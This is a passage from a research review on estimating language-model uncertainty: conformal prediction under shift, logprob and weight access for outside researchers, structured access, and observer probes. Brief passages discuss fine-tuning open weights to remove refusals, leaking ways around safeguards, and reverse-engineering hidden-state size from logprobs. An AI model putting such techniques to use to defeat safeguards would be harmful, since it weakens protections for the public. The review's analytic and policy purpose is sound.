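In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of coverage with 16 open-weight models and 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and several models missed it on more than half of the pairs.

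Their repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A small text model turns each question into a vector, and a classifier learns to distinguish calibration questions from new ones. If the classifier gives a calibration question a probability P of being new, the question's weight is P/(1 − P), adjusted for the number of questions in each group. To make the threshold more cautious, the method also adds an imaginary question with an infinite score and, by default, the largest weight of any real question.

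In the example, suppose the three highest-scoring calibration questions resemble the new subject and have a weight of 2 each, while the other six have 0.5 each. With a weight of 2 for the imaginary question, the total is 11, and 80 percent of that is 8.8. Added from the lowest score up, the weights reach 7 at a score of 0.62 and 9 at 0.85, so the threshold rises to 0.85. The set now includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, and the question that had one option in its set now has three.

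This raised median coverage for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets, and helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had missed the target by the most. It needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can fall below the target. The limit depends on how differently the scores behave on the old and new questions, and calculating it requires answers to the new ones. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model does much worse on new questions that look just like old ones.

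Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, ran eight small open-weight models at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. They then used each model in 4-bit form at a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90 percent. On MMLU-Pro, average coverage was 90.2 percent when calibration used the same settings and 63.9 percent when it used different ones. The worst choice of calibration settings gave an average of 50.8 percent. On common-sense questions, average coverage fell less, from 91.2 to 82.7 percent.

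Temperature can do this because it changes the probabilities. If the right option's raw score is 2 below its only rival's, its probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 2 but 0.018 at 0.5, so a threshold between those two probabilities admits it only at the higher temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser argue that precision also matters on its own. However, nine of the eleven mismatched settings in their main test also had a different temperature, and their later tests don't fully separate the two causes.

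Their simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, but it made the prediction sets larger. Mixing calibration data from all the settings worked much less well, with average coverage of 68.6 percent on MMLU-Pro.

For longer responses, a related method splits the text into claims and removes those with a risk score above a conformal threshold. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that this method's guarantee also often failed when the calibration data came from another source.

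A system can also adjust its threshold as it runs. *Green SARC* (2026) did this for a different quantity, the cost of an AI agent's work. A fixed bound calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8 percent of long ones against a target of 90 percent, so it was wider than necessary. The adaptive version lowers α by 0.018 after each miss, which widens the bound, and raises α by 0.002 after each success. This brought coverage to 90.0 percent. An agent's cost is known as soon as it finishes, but using the same method on a language model's answers would require someone to keep checking whether they were right.

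## Do outside researchers need open weights?

A company that trains a model can inspect all of it, but university groups, auditors and businesses that build on someone else's model see only what the developer releases. The table lists the minimum model access that each family of methods requires.

| Methods | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, verbal hedges, confidence divided among several answers | The text of one response |
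| Deg, EigV, SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy by counting samples | The text of several responses |
| A probe on an observer model | The text of one response, plus the weights of a different model |
| Sequence probability, P(True), Clustered Self-Assessment | Token probabilities for the response |
| Rainproof | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step |
| Likelihood ratio for unfamiliar inputs | Token probabilities for the *prompt*, from the fine-tuned model and its base model |
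| Linear probes, D-Score, Mahalanobis distance, AP-OOD | Hidden states |
| Prompt Embedding Probes, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB | The weights themselves, to train through them or alter them |
| Phrase and entity counts | The training corpus |

With an open-weight model, outside researchers can do everything in the table except the last row. With a closed model, they can do the first three rows using an ordinary account, and whether they can do the others depends on what the company's programming interface (API) returns.

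### Token probabilities from closed models

Developers call token probabilities "logprobs", because APIs return their logarithms. Dong (2025) introduced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box".

Google's newer models don't return logprobs. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and then failed with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. Someone replied on Google's developer forum that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs, though it isn't clear whether that person works for Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but in September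 2026 Google restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them. It also isn't clear from the reply whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October, returns logprobs.

Whether OpenAI provides logprobs depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol has no such setting, so it can't return logprobs either. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they return logprobs when they answer directly. Researchers can therefore measure these two models' token probabilities only in a mode that many users won't use. Ou and colleagues found that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes when a model reasons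 first, so results from direct answers may be a poor guide to how well the methods work with reasoning.

The API reference from xAI's *Inference API* lists logprobs as unsupported from Grok 4.20 onwards. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. It ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that part of the response empty. (Anthropic also has an interface of its own, which these rules don't necessarily describe.)

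Researchers can still sample several answers from all these models, but with less control than before. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, and for Claude 4.7 and later models it rejects any temperature below 1 and treats higher values as 1. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results for semantic entropy at 0.5, which these Claude models don't allow. Google Cloud announced that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom temperatures. Ignoring the setting is worse than rejecting it with an error, because a researcher could unknowingly publish results for a temperature of 0.5 that the model never used.

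Without logprobs, researchers can still estimate some probabilities by repeated sampling, but this takes many more requests. Suppose a model would judge its answer true with probability 0.75. Logprobs would give this figure in one short request. Counting how often the model says "true" in 20 requests gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.097, and reducing that to 0.022 takes 400 requests. This method works for a choice between "true" and "false" but not for the probability of a particular paragraph, because the model may never write the same paragraph twice.

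A company may withhold logprobs because they can reveal how it built the model. Token scores come from multiplying a hidden state by a fixed matrix. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but all the lists lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects 5,000 complete lists can compute how many dimensions they span and so learn the size of the hidden state. (Within each list, log probabilities differ from the scores by a constant, which adds at most one dimension.) *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of giving outsiders more access. The risk doesn't by itself explain the recent changes, since a company could make the calculation harder by returning logprobs for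 only the few most probable tokens.

### What researchers do with the weights

The most direct argument for open weights is that probes, adapters and most distance scores don't work without them. Open weights also let researchers compare a model at different stages of training, as Nakkiran and colleagues did when they measured Mistral 7B's calibration before and after preference training. With a closed model, outsiders usually see only the finished product, so they can't tell whether a fault came from pre-training or from something the developer did later.

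Downloaded weights also stay the same. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who reran an experiment under the old name after that date would have tested a different model. A hosted model's behaviour can also change while its name and version stay the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models processed images and recommended that affected users rerun their evaluations.

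Researchers who run a model on their own computers also don't need approval to continue a study or publish an unflattering result, as long as they follow the licence. By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop a conversation for review during agent work, which might interrupt a study that tries to provoke failures.

The best evidence of how researchers use this freedom comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) searched for papers that named any of eight open-weight model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, 557 in all, published between 2019 and 2024. They then read the papers that seemed to need the weights and recorded a use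 only if a passage clearly showed it. Because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, they also checked case by case whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service would have been enough.

They counted 258 papers that needed the weights, or 242 without duplicates. Many of these used the weights in more than one way.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
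| Examining internals, such as activations | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that named closed models and found that 137 used them, almost always just by prompting. None of the papers in their main sample fine-tuned a closed model. In a separate search, they found eight that did, all with versions of GPT-3.

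These figures don't show how often researchers in general need weights. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so every paper in the table needed the weights by definition. The sample also includes 49 papers on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The contrast with closed models partly follows from the rules of access, because researchers can't examine activations that a company doesn't provide. Finding out how many would choose to examine them would require a closed model with an API that gives more access.

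In one of the study's examples of examining a model, researchers edited single layers and found that even minor edits could cause unaligned responses on subjects such as finance. Experiments like this can show what information a model uses to produce its responses, which a probe alone can't.

### Supervised access as an alternative

Outside researchers can learn from a model's weights without having a copy of them. A company could keep the model on its own computers and let approved researchers run certain analyses there, an arrangement called structured access. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals for it by Shevlane (2022) and by Bucknall and Trager (2023). Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for audits. They also suggested APIs that would let auditors use white-box tools without receiving the parameters.

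A linear probe shows how this might work. The researcher sends the company 4,096 weights and a constant, the company applies them to the hidden state of a chosen token, and the researcher gets back one number per answer. To train the probe, the researcher could send about 1,400 labelled answers and have the company run the fitting program, so the company would not have to share the hidden states. But the company would have to limit the number of probes, because each score is a linear equation in the hidden state's 4,096 numbers. Someone who submitted 4,096 independent probes for the same token could solve for the whole hidden state.

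Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators who test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give such evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely, and the three levels are an attempt to do so.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
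|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Their "grey-box" category can include some hidden activations as well as token probabilities, so an evaluator at AL2 might be able to train a probe. At AL3, the evaluator could also compute gradients and fine-tune the model, and so could use every method in the first table except those that search the training corpus. The information could include details of the training data, but the evaluator couldn't count phrases in the corpus from a description of it.

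These levels would be of limited help to research on wrong answers. The amount of access depends on how dangerous the model might be, but a minor update can damage a model's calibration without making it more dangerous. Access would also go to evaluators working with the company, who would probably not include a doctoral student with an idea for a new uncertainty score.

Current practice is well short of AL3. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have only days to work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team in that position could compare repeated answers to a few thousand questions, but would have trouble collecting and checking labels for a probe, finding a suitable layer and testing the probe on other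 subjects.

Companies offer some approved outsiders more than the public gets, but usually this means access to different models. OpenAI gives approved organisations access to GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research, and its Daybreak programme has offered approved defenders models trained for security testing. Neither offer includes hidden states. Fine-tuning services come closer to white-box access, but Miller and colleagues note that these services provide little or no information about the process, which limits the scientific value of most work that uses them.

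Structured access could probably replace open weights for testing an existing method, because a researcher who knows which layer, token and formula to use can send that request to a company. It works less well when researchers don't yet know what to request. Orgad and colleagues tried many positions and layers before finding that the last token of the exact answer was the best place to probe, and they could not have found this through an interface that offered only the final hidden state of the response. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, can let outsiders analyse a model without seeing its weights, but Charnock and colleagues point out that all parties still have to be online at the same time and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

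The argument for accepting these limits is that an open release can't be undone. Charnock and colleagues worry that even a few vetted evaluators with deeper access might leak ways around a model's safeguards, or get help with a cyberattack from a version that never refuses requests. Companies can reduce those risks with confidentiality agreements, activity logs and accounts that expire. None of these measures works once anyone can download the model. A user can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't see this happening or take back the copies. If a model gives attackers little help, the research that an open release makes possible may outweigh this risk. The risk grows with the model's capabilities, so the argument for supervised access is strongest for the most capable models, which outsiders are least able to study now.

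### What open weights leave out

None of the open-weight models that Miller and colleagues studied has public pre-training data. Someone who downloads Llama 3 can read every activation and still not know whether a certain fact was in its training data. An open-data model such as OLMo 2 is therefore more useful for studying missing knowledge than a stronger model released with only its weights.

Weights also don't include the rest of a product. A chatbot may search the web, run programs or filter its text before the user sees it. OpenAI says its safety classifiers for GPT-5.6 can pause a response for several seconds while they check it, and that they sometimes block legitimate work. In OpenAI's service for building agents, software shortens the record of a long session in the background. If an agent gives a wrong figure after several hours, the software may have dropped the correct one from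 the record. A probe on the model's hidden states might still flag the answer, but the fault would be in the software, which isn't included with the weights.

Computing power is the other limit. Most of the models in the CSET study have 7 to 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 14 to 140 gigabytes, so one processor or a small group can run them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. Storing the weights alone takes at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the model takes additional memory, and training through it takes far more. Ou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through an online service, so it was in effect a black box for them even though its weights are public.

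### Investigating one false answer

In an example from Orgad and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct named Caerleon as the World Heritage town in southeast Wales 29 times out of 30, and gave the correct answer, Blaenavon, only once. An investigator's level of access to the model determines what they can learn about why it made this error.

From text alone, the investigator can first see that the mistake is stable. The semantic entropy of the 30 answers is only 0.15 nats, so a system that relied on semantic entropy would probably accept "Caerleon". The investigator can also reword the question, or reverse it and ask what Blaenavon is known for. If the model then mentions Blaenavon's World Heritage status, it has learned the fact in some form but doesn't produce it when asked the original question. A reference book or a second model could show that the answer is false. None of this shows how close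 the model came to the right answer, because one success in 30 is compatible with a probability anywhere from about 0.1 to 17 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval).

The investigator could determine that figure from token probabilities by adding "Blaenavon" to the prompt as the answer and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A result of 10 percent would suggest that Blaenavon was a close alternative to Caerleon, while 0.1 percent would mean that the single correct sample was luck. This requires an API that returns probabilities for text the investigator supplies, or at least includes "Blaenavon" among the alternatives it lists. The probabilities would still not explain the preference for Caerleon.

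With the weights, the investigator can look for signs of the right answer inside the model. Orgad and colleagues' probe did choose Blaenavon, though perhaps only by favouring lesser-known towns. A more direct test uses a second prompt on which the model reliably answers "Blaenavon", such as one that states the fact. The investigator copies hidden states from that run into the original one, a layer at a time, and records where the answer changes. This would show which layers determine the choice between the towns, but not whether the model had learned the fact in training, because the copied states come from a prompt that contained it. The investigator can also test the base version of Mistral 7B. If it gives Blaenavon a much higher probability, later training probably made the answer worse.

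To find out where the mistake came from, the investigator needs the training text, which Mistral has not published. If an open-data model makes the same mistake, the investigator could search its training text and count the passages that connect each town with World Heritage status. If almost none mention Blaenavon, the model probably lacked the fact, and retrieval would be a sensible remedy. If many passages wrongly say that Caerleon has the status, the model learned a common error. If the text often states the right answer, the model had the chance to learn it, and the investigator would go back to looking for the cause in the hidden states. To prove that particular passages caused the mistake, someone would have to retrain the model without them, which is realistic for a small model but far too expensive for most outsiders with a large one.

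## Do findings on open-weight models hold for closed ones?

Most experiments on hidden states used open-weight models with a few billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but many people use much larger closed models. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on closed models, so they need indirect evidence that the findings apply.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a capabilities index and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

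Other estimates are somewhat larger. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

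These figures compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, but uncertainty researchers seldom use the best open-weight models. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, nearly 140 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. The models in typical probe experiments are therefore much more than a few months behind current closed models.

### Reading a closed model's text with an open one

Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals can instead probe an observer, an open-weight model that reads the closed model's text. Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented names and dates worked nearly as well on an observer as on the model that wrote the text.

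*Grounding Probes* applies the idea to responses that should rely on a supplied source. The observer reads the source, the question and the finished response in a single pass, without writing anything. A program then takes four steps:

1. It averages the observer's hidden states over the tokens of the response, using a layer near the middle of the model.
2. It rescales each number in the resulting vector to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data.
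3. It reduces the vector to its 512 principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most.
4. It applies a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the source doesn't support some part of the response.

The third step limits memorisation. Without it, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on the test data. The step raised the test AUROC to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

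The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 others, written by six models. These are the results with Qwen2.5 14B as the observer.

| Model that wrote the responses | Responses with unsupported content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
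| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |

The probe works on both closed models, though less well than on the others. The difference may have little to do with the models being closed, because the GPT models also made far fewer errors, and those errors may have been subtler. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses contained any unsupported content, so the probe's figure for GPT-4 is uncertain.

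The training data included responses from all six models. In the strictest test, the researchers retrained the probe without one model's responses and removed every prompt that the training and test data shared. The probe's AUROC on the omitted model's responses changed by no more than about 0.02. The probe could do worse on a newer closed model, since all six date from 2023. The usual threshold of 0.5 worked poorly on the two GPT models. On summaries from another dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.70.

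In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared an observer with a probe on the writing model's own hidden states, which *Grounding Probes* doesn't do. They used small open-weight models and labelled every token as outside a false passage, the first token of one, or a later token in one. They trained five classifiers to find the first tokens, using hidden states either from Mistral 7B, which wrote the text, or from the smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, which only read it.

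They measure the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that begin a false passage, and the area is the average precision as the threshold loosens to catch more of these tokens. Flagging at random would give 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
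| Recurrent network with rules on label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules on label order | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The observer did better with three classifiers and worse with two. Its best result was 0.021 above Mistral's best, in a test with 57 first tokens and a single training run. This is too little evidence to show that observers are better, but it suggests that a smaller observer can be about as good. Gupta and Buscaldi call their evidence preliminary and note that they tested no writing model above 7 billion parameters. All of their models were open-weight, so the study doesn't test whether its findings hold for closed ones.

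Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied more recent closed models in *Pinocchio*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B instead of adding a probe. Given a question and an answer, the resulting judge outputs one of two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". They trained it on 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and tested it on 13 models whose responses were not in the training data. Its average AUROC was 0.818 for the five closed models and 0.812 for the eight open-weight ones. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the judge was trained, it was 0.804.

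As with RAGTruth's pooled tasks, a judge can score well here partly by recognising which benchmarks are hard. On new questions for the models it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.863 with all 20 benchmarks pooled but averaged 0.793 within single benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.653. The judge's probabilities also need adjusting for new models. On four open-weight ones, recalibrating with 100 labelled answers reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.259 to 0.058.

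### What an observer's success means

If an observer detects errors as well as a method that uses the writing model's own hidden states, the evidence may come from the text rather than from the writing model's uncertainty. For RAGTruth, the evidence is in the text almost by definition, because a response's label depends on its source and the observer reads both.

Answers to ordinary questions also contain such evidence. When Hayes and colleagues hid the question from their judge, its AUROC fell only from 0.863 to 0.805. On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the judge ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726. Difficulty can't explain this result, because it compares answers to the same question. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" barely changed the judge's performance, so it relied on more than hedging.

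Suppose two models both write that Blaenavon became a World Heritage Site in 2000, but one learned the fact and the other guessed. An observer that reads only the sentence has to give both the same score. That score can help check the answer, which is true either way, but it can't show a developer which model lacks the knowledge. A closed model's output may therefore be enough to catch its errors without access to its weights, but it reveals much less about why the model made them.

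Even when an observer succeeds, the writing model's hidden states may contain useful information that the observer's don't. Researchers could test this by training one detector on the observer's hidden states and another on both models' hidden states, then measuring the gain. Li, Ma and Wang made this kind of comparison for hidden states and outputs, but neither observer study made it for the two models.

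Even a model's stated confidence may not reflect knowledge of itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked 20 models for yes-or-no judgements of confidence on six benchmarks and reached the conclusion in its title. If that is right, a model's confidence may mostly reflect how hard a question looks to models in general, which an observer could also estimate.

### Why findings may not carry over

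Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer mistakes, but that a larger share of those mistakes are the same in every sample. Detectors trained on one model's errors can also miss errors from another. In an early experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained a judge only on answers from Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model. Its AUROC was 0.658 on GPT-5 mini and 0.687 on GPT-5.2, compared with about 0.88 for a judge trained on answers from all three models. The second judge also had more training data, so the variety of models may not explain the whole gain.

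Results also depend on how hard the questions are. Researchers often test sampling methods on short trivia questions. When Hayes and colleagues tested semantic entropy and similar scores on Llama 3.1 8B with harder benchmarks, the scores performed near chance, although the same program worked normally on easy questions. People may turn to the strongest closed models for hard problems.

Post-training also differs, and companies disclose little about it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and reporting the true odds of being right. A finding about calibration in one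 family of models may therefore not hold in another, whether or not the weights are public.

Long reasoning is harder to study in closed models because providers often summarise or hide it. Researchers can probe every token of an open-weight model's reasoning, including the point where the model dropped a correct answer, but may see only the conclusion from a closed model. They can't always avoid this problem by turning reasoning off. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared 13 open and closed models without reasoning where possible, but had to use the lowest reasoning setting for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off.

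Closed products also search the web and run programs. If a product repeats a mistake from a web page, its answer may agree with its source, so a probe for unsupported statements would not flag it. If the product doesn't show the page, an observer can't check the answer against it. Errors partway through a long task may be even harder to detect. Hayes and colleagues' judge had an AUROC of 0.53 on single steps of reasoning.

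### The same test on open and closed models

The most direct evidence comes from running the same method on open-weight and closed models, as Wang and Zhang did with 24 text-only methods. Their averages hide a difference between models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their three sets of open-ended questions. Deg scores the disagreement between sampled answers.

| Model | One stated confidence | Confidence divided among several answers | Deg, six responses | Divided confidence, averaged over five samples |
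|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.798 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.809 |

Deg beat both single-response methods on all three open-weight models but lost to both on GPT-5 mini. Someone who had tested only the open-weight models would have recommended generating six responses, but a single response with divided confidence works better on GPT-5 mini. The method in the last column did well on all four models, so it would have been a safer choice.

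Closed weights may not be the cause. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini both answered about 89 percent of the questions correctly, and Deg's AUROC was 0.719 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.740 for GPT-5 mini. It was 0.837 for the two less accurate Qwen3 models. The large open-weight model was thus similar to the closed one, possibly because sampling works less well on the few errors that strong models still make. On the other two sets of questions, though, Deg did better on DeepSeek-V3.2 than on any other model. The study included only one closed model, so its results can't separate the effects of size, training and reasoning.

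*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) tested five commercial models. It grouped sampled answers by meaning and used each group's share of the samples as the confidence, which was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. The table above measures ranking rather than calibration, so both results can be right.

Few studies test the same method on both open and closed models when the method needs more than the generated text. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) reports semantic entropy results for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B but not for GPT-4o mini, because the software required token scores. A version of semantic entropy that only counts samples would not have needed them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used only open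 models for a similar reason. Corpus counts are easier to transfer, since Min and colleagues' QuCo-RAG also improved GPT models' answers by using OLMo 2's corpus in place of the GPT models' undisclosed training data.

For some tasks, small open-weight models offer no useful comparison. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each, which had to be at least 50 percent. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Despite their narrow range, the probabilities ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714. A model with 8 billion parameters would probably settle few or none of these conjectures, and AUROC can't be calculated without successes.
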